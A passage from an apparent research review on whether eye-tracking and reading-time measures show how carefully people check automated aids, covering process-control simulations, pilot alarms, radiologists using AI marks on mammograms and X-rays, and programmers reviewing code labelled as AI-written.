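In the earlier trials, the students who caught the error had not read more slowly than the others. This counts against the idea that more careful readers catch more errors, which the faulty trial alone might have suggested. Manzey and colleagues think these students noticed the contradiction and then took longer to examine it.

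Looking longer may instead have led students to the discovery. The click log could help decide between these explanations because it contains the order in which students opened the readings. If the successful students were already slower on readings they opened before the first contradictory one, some of the extra time came before the discovery. If noticing came first, a sudden increase in time per reading could help a researcher tell when someone has spotted a problem.

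The same uncertainty affects a study of pilots by Schriver and colleagues (2008), which Manzey and colleagues cite in support. Expert pilots gave more attention to the relevant instruments during a failure, and more attention to them was associated with more accurate decisions.

### Opening a reading without taking it in

The 11 students who opened everything and still followed the wrong diagnosis may have seen the contradiction and trusted the aid anyway, or they may have opened the readings without taking them in. Their unchanged pace suggests the second explanation, but Manzey and colleagues did not consider this conclusive and ran another experiment.

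The second experiment appeared in both *Misuse of automation* (2010), by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, and the 2012 paper, as Experiment 2. The participants, groups and results are the same, so it counts as one piece of evidence. All 88 participants were engineering students using the most automated version of the aid. Half of them received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Every student then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. As soon as a student accepted or rejected this last diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the student answered questions about what the aid had proposed, which readings they had opened and how the critical readings related to each other.

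An early failure of the aid made students check more completely. In the longer sessions, students who had experienced one opened 97.4% of the necessary readings while the aid was right, compared with 92.0% for students who had not. Verification time, measured from the alarm to the student's decision, did not differ reliably between these groups, so measuring time alone would have missed the change in checking.

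Students who had seen the aid fail early also made fewer commission errors. Two of 44 followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen the aid fail before. The results don't establish that more complete checking caused this difference, because the researchers compared completeness only in the longer sessions, where students had received 20 correct diagnoses and error rates hardly differed. In those sessions, two of 22 students with an early failure and three of 22 without one followed the wrong diagnosis. Nearly all of the overall difference came from the shorter sessions, where none of the 22 students with an early failure followed it, compared with six of the 22 without one.

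Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, six had not opened everything they needed. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, when it had been much lower. A normal flow would have fit the aid's diagnosis. The fourth could not recall how two critical readings related to each other. Only one of the 11 correctly reported the contradictory information, and this student could not clearly explain why they had followed the aid. Among the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

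Reichenbach and colleagues interpret the four cases as looking without seeing, meaning that the students opened the decisive information but did not register it. This fits the data, but the questions tested memory, and the students could have registered a reading and forgotten it a few seconds later. The students who rejected the diagnosis had noticed a contradiction, which gave them a reason to remember the readings. A student who had just accepted the diagnosis might have reported a normal flow because the diagnosis implied one. The study did not use an eye tracker, so the students might also have clicked on a reading without looking at it.

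Eye tracking can rule out this last possibility. Manzey and colleagues cite a simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) in which pilots looked at their flight management system's mode indicator and still got the mode wrong. Duley and colleagues had reported a similar effect in 1997, in a test of display position. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* describes an experiment in which participants guided a convoy of three vehicles with route suggestions from an automated agent. The researchers used eye movements to investigate whether people who accepted a wrong suggestion had been complacent or had processed the information incorrectly.

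Complete checking still has value. In earlier AutoCAMS experiments by Bahner and colleagues, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of those who did had not checked it properly, and only a minority of the people who had opened all the necessary information made the error.

### Dwell time and missed failures

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, used an eye tracker to study how alarms affect monitoring. Thirty-nine student pilots flew a simulated unmanned aircraft, searched the ground for targets and watched a set of gauges for system failures. One group had no alarm, and a second had an alarm that was always right. The other two had alarms that were right 60% of the time, one prone to false alarms and the other to missing failures. The pilots knew which kind of mistake to expect.

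Researchers distinguish between relying on an alarm, which means not checking the gauges while it is silent, and complying with it, which means turning to the gauges quickly when it sounds. Missed failures should reduce reliance, and false alarms should reduce compliance. The share of gaze on the gauges measures reliance, and the delay between the alarm and the first look at them measures compliance.

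| Alarm | Share of gaze on gauges, low workload | Failures detected, low workload | Failures detected, high workload | Delay before first look at gauges, high workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 100% | 92% | 19 s |
| Always right | 5.7% | 100% | 100% | 4.5 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 11.3% | 100% | 42% | 16 s |
| Prone to misses | 18.6% | 100% | 58% | 4.0 s |

As predicted, pilots whose alarm tended to miss failures looked at the gauges the most, and pilots whose alarm often sounded when nothing had failed were slow to look when it went off. But the groups that looked more were not better at detecting failures. The pilots with the perfect alarm looked at the gauges least and caught every failure, because the alarm signaled when to look.

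Wickens and colleagues conclude that the extra looking in the miss-prone group did not improve detection. Their data can't really settle this, because they report the share of gaze only for periods of low workload, when every group detected every failure and detection could not have improved. Detection did vary under high workload, but they report no gaze shares for those periods. The shares are also approximate, since the figures for the four areas of the screen add up to between 104% and 111% in each group.

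Delays before the first look need similar caution. Under high workload, false alarms lengthened the average response by about 19 seconds compared with the perfect alarm, but delayed the first look by only 11.5 seconds. Wickens and colleagues infer that the pilots spent the remaining 7.5 seconds or so making sure the alarm was genuine. That difference would be a useful measure of scrutiny if both averages covered the same failures, but they probably don't. In the group without an alarm, the average response came after 11.5 seconds and the average first look after 19 seconds, even though people can't respond to a gauge before they have looked at it.

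A larger experiment, *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), had 96 participants monitor three automated displays that were right 70%, 85% and 95% of the time. Participants spread their gaze roughly equally over all three, and their detection of failures changed little with reliability. The researchers suggest that people who monitor several automated displays trust or distrust the system as a whole. Looking equally at each display isn't necessarily a mistake, because the best schedule in Bagheri and Jamieson's model did not depend on reliability either.

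Participants overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm directs the operator to an event to check, whereas a miss gives them no reason to look at that moment. Only unprompted looks can catch a miss, but total dwell time on a display combines them with looks prompted by an alarm.

Most of the experiments in this section used students, who have had hours rather than years to get used to an aid. Metzger and Parasuraman's *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* instead tested experienced air traffic controllers, to see how the reliability of an aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft affected their performance and mental workload. Long experience could make gaze a worse measure of how closely people check, because experts have had more time to develop a routine they follow without much thought.

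### Gaze as a measure of trust

People who trust a system have less reason to check it, so some researchers use gaze as an inverse measure of trust. Questionnaires interrupt the task and give only occasional readings, whereas an eye tracker records continuously. Hergeth and colleagues tested the idea in a driving simulator (*Keep Your Scanners Peeled*). Their 35 participants worked on a visually demanding task while the car drove itself. Those who reported more trust tended to monitor the automation less often, and those whose trust grew during the session tended to check less over time.

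*Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity* reports similar results and also measures the skin's electrical activity, which rises with arousal. People who reported more trust in the automated vehicle watched the road less, gave more attention to another task, and had lower skin activity. These results correlate gaze with questionnaire answers, so they do not show whether the drivers who looked less often would have missed more failures.

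*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021), a review of trust measures, separates trust as an attitude from the behaviour that may result from it. Looking is a behaviour, and how a person behaves also depends on how risky the situation seems to them. A driver who distrusts the car might still look away from the road to deal with an urgent message, and a driver who trusts it completely might watch the road out of boredom.

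In the AutoCAMS experiment with early failures, students' trust in the aid fell sharply after its first wrong diagnosis, then slowly recovered as it got later faults right. Their checking did not decline as their trust returned, and they kept opening nearly all the necessary readings. Between groups, less trust went with more complete checking, as expected if checking is an inverse measure of trust. But a researcher using checking to track one group's trust over time would have missed the recovery.

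This differs from the driving simulator, where monitoring fell as trust rose. The tasks may explain the difference. In AutoCAMS, an alarm announced each fault, and the students had instructions to check the diagnosis before going on. In the self-driving car, every look at the road took time from a demanding task, and nothing signaled when to check. Gaze may follow trust more closely when people are free to decide whether to check.

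Research on trust has recently turned to how predictably gaze moves as well as how much of it each display receives. Gaze transition entropy measures how hard it is to guess which area a person will look at next:

H = −Σᵢ πᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ,

where πᵢ is the share of gaze transitions that start from area i, and pᵢⱼ is the chance that a transition from area i goes to area j. An operator who looks at three gauges in strict rotation has an entropy of 0 bits, because each look determines the next. An operator who always picks one of the other two gauges at random has an entropy of 1 bit. Both could spend exactly a third of their time on each gauge, so dwell time would not separate them. Interpreting the entropy still requires a standard for the task, since a low value could come from a disciplined scan or from a habit that the operator follows without taking anything in.

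## Experiments on readers of medical images

Radiologists search images for signs of disease, such as nodules (small round growths in the lung). Researchers can use this task to test unusually directly whether looking leads to detection. A biopsy or years of follow-up can establish whether a patient had cancer, and an expert can mark the tumour on the image. Researchers can then time how long a radiologist looked at that spot, both when they reported the tumour and when they missed it. In the AutoCAMS experiments, by contrast, the evidence against a wrong diagnosis was spread over several readings.

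### Three kinds of miss

In 1978, Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded the eye movements of readers searching chest X-rays for nodules, and sorted the missed nodules by how long the reader had looked at them. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) gives their two cut-offs as a distance of 2.8° from the nodule and a time of 600 ms. At a viewing distance of 60 cm, 2.8° is about 3 cm on the screen.

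| Kind of miss | Gaze within 2.8° of the nodule | Interpretation | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search error | None | The reader never looked at the nodule | 30% |
| Recognition error | Under 600 ms | The reader looked but didn't pick it out from the background | 25% |
| Decision error | Over 600 ms | The reader picked it out and dismissed it | 45% |

By this classification, the readers had looked at about 70% of the nodules they missed. Searching more of the image could have prevented only the other 30% of misses.

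The distinction between recognition and decision errors is doubtful. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, a review of how people miss further targets after finding one, objects that different abnormalities take different times to recognise. Suppose a reader needs 300 ms to recognise a large nodule and 900 ms to recognise a faint one behind a rib. If they look at each for 700 ms and report neither, both count as decision errors, although the reader probably never recognised the faint one. The reader may also have spent that time looking at something else within the 3 cm, such as the rib.

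The distance cut-off matters too, because people can see a nodule without looking straight at it. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes one study that found a radius of 3.5° most effective for detecting nodules. In another, which showed each X-ray for only 300 ms, detection halved when the nodule was 5° from where the reader was looking. A circle with a 3.5° radius has 56% more area than one with a 2.8° radius, so a researcher who used the larger circle would count fewer misses as search errors.

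The share of each type of error also depends on the kind of image. According to *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, decision errors are the most common kind on chest X-rays but fairly rare on chest CT scans, which show the lungs as a stack of thin slices. In a simulated flight through the colon, most misses were recognition errors and almost none were search errors.

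### Looking time on found and missed nodules

Longer looking does not reliably lead to detection, since readers looked at many of the nodules they missed for a long time. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of research on lung cancer detection, reports that when readers looked at a nodule but missed it, they looked for an average of 3.10 seconds. When they correctly passed over healthy tissue, they made 50% to 80% of their decisions within the first second. They had looked at 80% of the places they reported for more than three seconds.

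A long look seems to be better evidence that there is something to find than that the reader will report it. In one study covered by the review, there was a nodule at every spot that a reader looked at for more than three seconds without reporting one. The review warns against generalising from a single study, but the result suggests that researchers could use gaze data to flag places where someone looked for a long time and then raised no objection. They could do this without assuming that a long look is a careful one.

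The trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging describes an experiment in which radiologists searched CT scans containing 157 nodules. They spent an average of three minutes and 16 seconds on each scan, and their gaze passed close to 26.7% of the lung tissue. They correctly reported a nodule 992 times, and in 990 of those cases the nodule was within 50 pixels of a point where they had looked. This doesn't prove that they had to look there to notice the nodule, because someone who spots a nodule out of the corner of their eye will usually look at it before marking it.

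Each reader's gaze passed near 86 to 143 of the nodules, and readers reported between 47% and 83% of these. Readers who searched more of the lung tended to find more nodules, but the correlation was only moderate, as one would expect if readers differ this much in recognising the nodules they look near.

Wu and Wolfe point out that radiologists look at less of an image as they gain experience, because they learn where a tumour is unlikely to be. A novice can therefore search more of an image than an expert without working more carefully.

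### The gorilla in the lung scan

Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) ran the best-known experiment demonstrating looking without seeing in radiology. They asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules and inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last scan. The gorilla appeared on five slices and was easy to see in control conditions, but 20 of the radiologists didn't notice it.

Wu and Wolfe applied the three kinds of miss to the recordings. The radiologists who missed the gorilla spent nearly six seconds on the slices that contained it, but looked at the gorilla for an average of only 329 ms. This is below the 600 ms cut-off, and Wu and Wolfe conclude that most of the misses were recognition errors. Some may have been search errors, because an average doesn't show how many of the 20 looked at the gorilla at all. The slices containing the gorilla were on the screen for about 18 times as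 long as the radiologists looked at it, so a log of screen time would have greatly overstated how long they inspected it.

Wu and Wolfe argue that radiologists missed the gorilla because they were searching for small, round, white objects, and it was none of these. Radiologists have objected that gorillas don't occur in lungs, whereas a radiologist looking for pneumonia knows that a patient might also have cancer. But researchers have run similar experiments with realistic abnormalities. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (2024) reviews five radiology papers, in which the unexpected objects included a large breast mass.

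### Reading images with AI marks

Many hospitals now use AI systems that mark suspicious areas on an image. In 2025, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues reported in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* how such marks change where radiologists look. Twelve radiologists read the mammograms of 150 women, 75 of whom had breast cancer, once with an AI system and once without. The system scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100.

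*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller experiment in which three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, first with boxes around suspicious areas and again at least two weeks later without them. The researchers told the radiologists that the boxes came from an AI system, but had chosen the boxes so that they were right 80% of the time. The gaze results cover only images where a box correctly marked a lesion.

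| Measure | Mammograms, without AI | Mammograms, with AI | Chest X-rays, change with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s (not a reliable difference) | +4.9 s |
| Time looking at the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | +1.3 s |
| Time before first look at the lesion | 3.4 s | 3.8 s (not a reliable difference) | −1.3 s |
| Share of breast or lungs covered | 11.1% | 9.5% | +10.5 percentage points |

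In both experiments, the radiologists looked at the lesion for longer when the AI marked it. Coverage fell for the mammograms but rose for the X-rays. Matsumoto and colleagues suggest that the image and the task may explain this difference, but the order of the sessions may also explain it. Their radiologists always read with the boxes first, so familiarity with the task may have made them quicker and less thorough the second time.

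The levels of coverage in the two experiments are not comparable. Gommers and colleagues counted the area within 2.5° of a fixation, while Matsumoto and colleagues counted every small square that the path of the gaze crossed. Saccades across the lungs therefore added to coverage in Matsumoto and colleagues' X-ray experiment, although people take in very little during a saccade.

Accuracy improved in both experiments. For the mammograms, the readers' AUC for telling cancer cases from healthy ones rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, rose from 81.7% to 87.2%, although this increase was not quite statistically reliable. For the X-rays, each radiologist identified more of the lesions that had a correct box.

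The extra time on the lesion may not have caused these gains. A mark draws the reader's gaze, but it also shows what the AI concluded, and a reader can adopt that conclusion without examining the tissue more closely. Adopting the AI's conclusions would have worked well in the mammogram experiment. Jeremy Wolfe noted that the AI alone did better than the radiologists who used it, in an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*.

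The radiologists may also have searched differently than they would at work, because half of the women in the test had cancer. Wolfe puts the figure for a North American screening population at about 0.4%, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025). People miss more targets when targets are rare. In an experiment that Brunyé and colleagues describe, detection fell from about 93% to 70% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

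### When the AI is wrong

To test whether gaze reveals over-reliance, researchers need cases where the AI is wrong. For *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) chose 60 mammogram cases, including 14 cancers the AI had missed and 14 false alarms. Ten experienced readers from the British screening programme read all the cases without AI and again six weeks later with it.

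For the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their gaze hardly changed, although the drop from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second was statistically reliable. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a median reading time of 25 seconds for cases without any AI marks, and over that time the drop comes to about one fixation, from 12 to 11. Both rates are far below the roughly four eye movements a second that people normally make, so the researchers presumably counted only some of the fixations.

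For the false alarms, fixations became slightly shorter with AI, 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56, but readers correctly cleared a median of 39% of these healthy women, compared with 21% without AI. One possible reason for the improvement is that the system displayed marks with scores as low as 10 out of 100, and a low score may have reassured readers about something they would otherwise have found suspicious. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes Taib and colleagues, who interpret the shorter fixations as a more superficial review. If they are right, readers made better decisions on these cases while reviewing them more superficially.

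The same researchers attribute the missed cancers to reduced search effort, but their averages can't establish this. The fixation rate covers the whole image, so it doesn't show whether a reader who missed a cancer had looked at it. The published results also don't compare the gaze of readers who caught a given cancer with that of readers who missed it.

An AI error could lead to a miss in at least two ways. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports experiments in which a wrong mark probably drew people's search away from other areas. In one of them, people were also more likely to find a cancer but call it benign when a wrong mark was present. Closer search would help only with the first problem. Sorting misses by gaze on the tumour could distinguish the two problems, because diverted search should lead to search errors and changed judgment to decision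 errors. The experiment with 12 radiologists found no reliable difference in the numbers of search, recognition and decision errors with and without AI, but the AI in that experiment was usually right.

Matsumoto and colleagues included 12 X-rays with a lesion but no box. They did not analyse gaze on these images, but the radiologists' usual pace can be compared with their results.

| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
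|---|---|---|---|
| Median reading time, session without boxes | 10.2 s | 4.4 s | 8.6 s |
| Median reading time, session with boxes | 14.6 s | 5.2 s | 13.2 s |
| Unmarked lesions found, session without boxes | 7 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Unmarked lesions found, session with boxes | 8 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

The times come from images where the box was correct. Radiologist 2 was the fastest in both sessions. This radiologist found the most unmarked lesions in the session without boxes, but also raised many more false alarms than the others, and found the fewest unmarked lesions in the session with boxes. Fast reading was therefore linked to missing more lesions only when there was an AI to rely on. With three readers and 12 images, this result is only suggestive, but it shows why researchers who want to detect over-reliance also need to observe each person working without the AI.

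### Judging a machine's alignment

Radiologists using AI still have to read the image themselves, but participants in an experiment by Cho, Taylor and Unberath, reported in *Misjudging the Machine* (2024), only had to judge the machine's output. In some operations, software aligns a 3D scan made beforehand with an X-ray taken during surgery. A person has to check the result because the correct alignment isn't known at that point. The researchers simulated alignments with known errors and showed them in three displays. One had only an outline of the scan over the X-ray, another added circles around possible mismatches, and the third added arrows to features that might match better.

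They divided each X-ray into patches and gave more weight to patches where the two images differed more. Weighted fixation duration is

FD = Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of patch i and dᵢ is the time spent fixating it. Someone who looks for one second at a patch with a weight of 0.2 and three seconds at one with a weight of 0.8 scores 2.6. Reversing the times gives 1.4.

People with higher scores judged the size of the alignment error more accurately, and a weighted count of fixations gave nearly the same result. Among these studies, this is the most direct evidence that people who look at the right place judge a machine's output more accurately. Gaze transition entropy, which measures how unpredictably gaze moves between areas, was unrelated to accuracy.

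This evidence is weak, however. The researchers recruited 22 people with a background in medical imaging or image processing and had to exclude 12 because the eye tracking failed. The score also depends on the image. If the second patch in the example had a weight of 0.5, the same gaze would score 1.7 instead of 2.6. Unless the weights were rescaled for each image, badly misaligned images would tend to produce higher scores. If bad misalignments are also easier to judge, a correlation would then appear even if everyone looked at the images in the same way. The statistical model allowed for differences between people but not between images.

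Both the circles and the arrows changed fixation count and duration, and the researchers' earlier work had found some displays more effective than others. A display that made the errors clearer could have changed both gaze and accuracy without either causing the other.

### From images to text and code

A wrong year in an AI answer or a wrong operator in a line of code has a location, just as a nodule does. A researcher can measure how long a person looks at it and check whether someone who missed it never looked, looked briefly, or looked for a long time and accepted it. The gorilla experiment also has a counterpart in text. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) had physicians interpret four written radiology reports, one of which contained either a finding in the wrong place or a quotation from the television series *Doctor Who*, and measured how many noticed.

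The cut-offs for images don't carry over to text. A look of 600 ms may be enough to recognise a nodule, but in a paragraph it covers only a few words. Radiologists can also learn a lot from a single glance. In one experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, they classified about 70% of chest X-rays correctly after seeing each for 200 ms. Nobody can check a paragraph that quickly, so a lack of fixations is stronger evidence of a missed check in text than in an image.

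Some errors in text and code are conflicts between two places. For example, one function may return a distance in metres while another treats the number as feet. Each line is correct by itself, and a reviewer can look at both for a long time without comparing them. Dwell time on either line can't separate search, recognition and decision errors, because the reviewer has to recognise a conflict rather than an object. Gaze transitions between the two lines would be more informative.

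Omissions are even harder to study with eye tracking, because there is nothing in the output to look at. If an AI summary leaves out a warning from the source, the researcher can mark that warning in the source as an area of interest and see whether the reader looked at it. If the source isn't on the screen, or only an expert would know to expect the missing point, there is no area to mark, and the researcher can only ask whether the reader noticed the omission.

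## Experiments on code reviewers and programmers using AI code

In code review, programmers read someone else's code, often without running it, to look for faults. Researchers were tracking reviewers' eyes long before AI systems wrote much code. These earlier experiments are still useful because they usually recorded whether people found the faults, or how quickly, while many of the newer experiments with AI code recorded neither.

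### The first scan through a file

*Analyzing Individual Performance of Source Code Review Using Reviewers' Eye Movement* (Uwano, Nakamura and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment in which five graduate students each reviewed six C programs of 12 to 23 lines. Each program had one planted fault in its logic, such as a loop that stopped one step too early. The students knew that there was exactly one fault, and the researchers explained beforehand what each program was supposed to do. Students kept looking until they explained the fault correctly or five minutes had passed.

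The students tended to read the whole program quickly from top to bottom before concentrating on a few lines. In the first 30% of the review time, they looked at 72.8% of the lines. The researchers called this first reading a scan, and defined the first scan time as the time a student took to read 80% of the lines that weren't blank.

Students who scanned quickly took longer to find the fault. When the first scan took less than 0.8 times the average, they needed up to 2.5 times the average time to find the fault. When the scan took longer than that, they found the fault in less than the average time. The researchers gave no correlation coefficient. The result is based on 27 reviews by only five people, after three reviews with poor tracking were discarded.

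This evidence is in one respect stronger than it looks, because the time to find the fault includes the first scan, so a slow scan should lengthen the total unless it saves time later. But students may also discover the fault during the first scan. A student who notices something odd on line 8 and studies it for 20 seconds before reading on will have a long first scan and will probably find the fault quickly. In that case, the scan was long because the student had noticed the problem. To rule this out, researchers could exclude the time students spent on the faulty line during the scan.

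Sharif, Falcone and Maletic (2012), in *An eye-tracking study on the role of scan time*, repeated the experiment with a larger group that included experts and novices. The experts performed better than the novices despite shorter scan times. So although a short scan may be a bad sign for a particular reviewer, it may be a good sign when comparing reviewers. A rule that flagged everyone with a short first scan would flag many of the best reviewers, and a rule based on logged review speed could do the same.

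Uwano and colleagues also interviewed the students twice about what they had been thinking. When the students were shown only the code, they described general strategies, such as reading the main function first. When they watched a replay of their own eye movements, they gave more specific answers. One said they hadn't checked the condition of a loop, and another said they had assumed some input code was correct because it was written in a typical way. Replays could help researchers find lines that a reviewer saw but didn't examine, although people may invent explanations afterwards.

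### Time on the faulty line

A more direct measure is how long people look at the fault itself. Khojah and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Chandrika and colleagues in which reviewers' fixation time on buggy code correlated with the number of bugs they found. But this correlation doesn't show how much of that time came before they found the bugs.

Smith, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Human Attention During Localization of Memory Bugs in C Programs*, compared people who found a bug with people who didn't. They asked 21 programmers to locate up to eight memory-management bugs in three large open-source programs. In a memory leak, for example, a program reserves memory and never releases it. The programmers read a description of the symptoms and searched the code without running it, for up to 30 minutes per bug. They then entered the line number they thought caused the problem and explained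 what was wrong. Two of the researchers graded each answer from 0 to 5, and about 18% of the locations received full marks.

Programmers fixated the faulty line even when they failed to identify the bug. In the terms used for radiologists, these failures were recognition or decision errors rather than search errors. Programmers who succeeded returned to the line, spent longer on it, or both. But they also had to type in its number and explain the bug, so they had a reason to look at it again after recognising the problem. The extra looking is therefore poor evidence that longer inspection led them to find the bug.

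Total time did not reliably predict success either. The easiest bug took an average of 645 seconds, and answers about its location scored an average of 4.78 out of 5. One of the memory leaks took 1,241 seconds and scored 1.86. Across the eight bugs, those that took longer on average tended to have lower average scores (a correlation of −0.61), but this depends almost entirely on the easiest bug. Without it, the correlation is −0.03. The average length of a fixation was not clearly related to difficulty.

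Time on a task also differs from time spent looking at the code. On average, 58% of the programmers' fixations fell on the code, but for some bugs this share ranged from 10% to 90% across programmers. Most of the other fixations were on the bug report. Programmers took a long time on the memory leak with the low score but made relatively few fixations on the code, probably because the report was hard to interpret.

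*Challenging the Eye-Mind Link Hypothesis* (2025) compares heatmaps of where fixations accumulated for students who did and didn't identify the error in a piece of code. The heatmaps looked similar, and the paper concludes that the link between eye and mind may not hold when people debug programs. The data don't support so broad a conclusion. The statistical test found no reliable difference between the groups in one exercise (p = 0.88), but found one in each of the other two (p = 0.0004 and 0.0007). A heatmap also combines many people and many moments, so it can hide a difference on the one line that matters.

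Khojah and colleagues also cite a code comprehension experiment by Park and colleagues, in which total review time did not depend on whether the code was logically correct. This fits the finding from ordinary reading that readers slow down only at the errors they notice.

*A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes research showing that reviewers struggle with faults they can find only by combining information from different parts of a program. Reviewers with greater working memory were better at finding them. Counting gaze transitions between the parts may underestimate how well these reviewers check, because someone who remembers what a distant function does has less need to look back at it.

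### Changing the name of the author

To find out whether people review AI code differently, researchers can show the same code with different labels. Bertram and colleagues did this in 2020 with patches, which are small changes that fix a fault in a program. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, explain that automatic repair tools had written all the patches, but that Bertram and colleagues labelled some as human work and others as machine work. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system that writes text and code.)

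When a patch was labeled as machine-written, reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests, which are short programs that check whether the code behaves as expected. The average length of their saccades did not change. Measuring gaze only on the code might have made the reviewers seem less careful with machine patches. But a good test can reveal a fault that is hard to see in the code, so looking at the tests may have been a sensible way to check.

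Huang and colleagues (2020) combined eye tracking with brain imaging and varied who appeared to have written the code. According to Tang and colleagues, reviewers were less likely to accept changes that appeared to come from a machine and more likely to accept those that appeared to come from a woman. Acceptance rates measure how strict people are with each kind of author, but not how well they find faults.

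In a more recent experiment, *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) asked 37 students to review six patches for a program that draws charts. Each patch came from either a senior developer paid $100 an hour or a developer paid $40 an hour, and had either high or low priority. The priority label affected how long the students took and how they distributed their gaze. They put more visual effort into high-priority patches and rated them as better, but were no more likely to accept them.

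The author's seniority changed where the students looked but made no reliable difference to their performance, including how many answers they got right. A label can therefore change where people look without measurably changing how well they review. However, the paper's description of its method is inconsistent. In one passage, each participant fixes two bugs with help from a colleague or GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, instead of reviewing six patches. The results deserve less weight until the researchers resolve this inconsistency.

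### Code with an AI label

Khojah and colleagues tested whether professionals review code differently when they believe an AI system wrote it. Their 32 participants came from 20 organisations and had an average of seven years' experience. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, adapted from open-source programs. The researchers used versions from before October 2021 to make sure people had written all of the original code.

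The researchers chose seven segments of between 2 and 25 lines. Each participant saw AI labels in two of the four files, and the researchers rotated the labels so that each segment was labelled for some participants but not for others. The researchers asked participants to imagine working for a company that allowed code from an internal chatbot, CodeForgeAI, as long as the author labelled it. Each label gave the chatbot's name, the date and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. The editor highlighted both the label and the code below it.

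The researchers modelled total fixation time on a segment with a gamma distribution, which suits positive quantities with a few very large values. Its mean is

average fixation time = α / β,

where α determines the shape of the distribution and β is the same for all segments. The label added 0.33 to the logarithm of α, with a 95% credible interval from 0.09 to 0.56. Adding 0.33 to a logarithm multiplies the original number by e^0.33, or about 1.39. The label therefore raised expected fixation time by about 39%, with an interval from 9% to 75%, before the model's adjustments for individual segments.

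Participants spent about 15 seconds on one six-line segment without the label and about 5 seconds more with it. On the 25-line segment, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. It made little difference to the time spent on the shortest segments. Khojah and colleagues conclude that the extra time grows with the complexity of the code. The extra seconds would grow somewhat even if the percentage were constant, because a 39% increase adds 2 seconds to a 5-second inspection and 10 seconds to a 25-second one. The estimates for individual segments are too uncertain to show that the percentage also grows.

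The average length of saccades within a segment hardly changed. The estimated change was 0.01 on a logarithmic scale, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.10, which corresponds to a range from a 7% decrease to an 11% increase. Saccades averaged roughly 85 to 110 pixels in all conditions, so an 11% increase would be about 11 pixels, or half the length of a word by the researchers' estimate. They can therefore rule out a large change.

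These results would be misleading if the time on a labelled segment included time spent reading the label. Two details suggest that Khojah and colleagues excluded that time, though they don't say so outright. They give the length of one labelled function as five lines, which is correct only if the label's lines aren't counted. Their plots of individual gaze paths also show the prompt in a different colour from the code.

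Small eye-tracking errors could still have caused some fixations on the label to be recorded as fixations on the code directly below it. But this would add similar amounts of time to short and long segments, and the shortest segments showed almost no increase. Such errors are therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect.

Even with the label's text excluded, the extra time may not have come from participants' belief that an AI system wrote the code. The highlighting made the code more conspicuous, and the prompt gave participants something to compare it with. In interviews, 14 participants said they had used the prompt. Five treated it as a requirement for the code, seven used it as documentation to help them understand the code, and two did both. Those who treated it as a requirement looked back and forth between the prompt and the code, and every return to the code added to its fixation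 time. To isolate the effect of the supposed author, researchers could also highlight the unlabelled segments and add a human programmer's description of the task.

The interviews also showed that people can spend extra time looking for different things. Twelve participants said they changed their criteria for labelled code. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and looked for poor style or inconsistencies with the rest of the program. Those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. Two reviewers could therefore spend the same time on the same lines but have different chances of finding a logical fault. Khojah and colleagues found no consistent gaze pattern that distinguished participants who changed their criteria from those who didn't.

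One test manager with six years' experience trusted AI code more than human code and reported paying little attention to AI code unless there was time to spare. Yet this participant spent more time on the labelled segments than on the unlabelled ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if trust always reduced looking.

### Do short saccades mean a thorough review?

Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants reviewed labelled and unlabelled code equally thoroughly. This conclusion assumes that short saccades are a sign of thoroughness. Smith and colleagues' results give the assumption some support, since successful programmers had shorter average distances between fixations than unsuccessful ones and returned to the same pieces of code more often. But both measures cover the whole task, so some of the short eye movements could have occurred while people were studying a bug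 they had already noticed.

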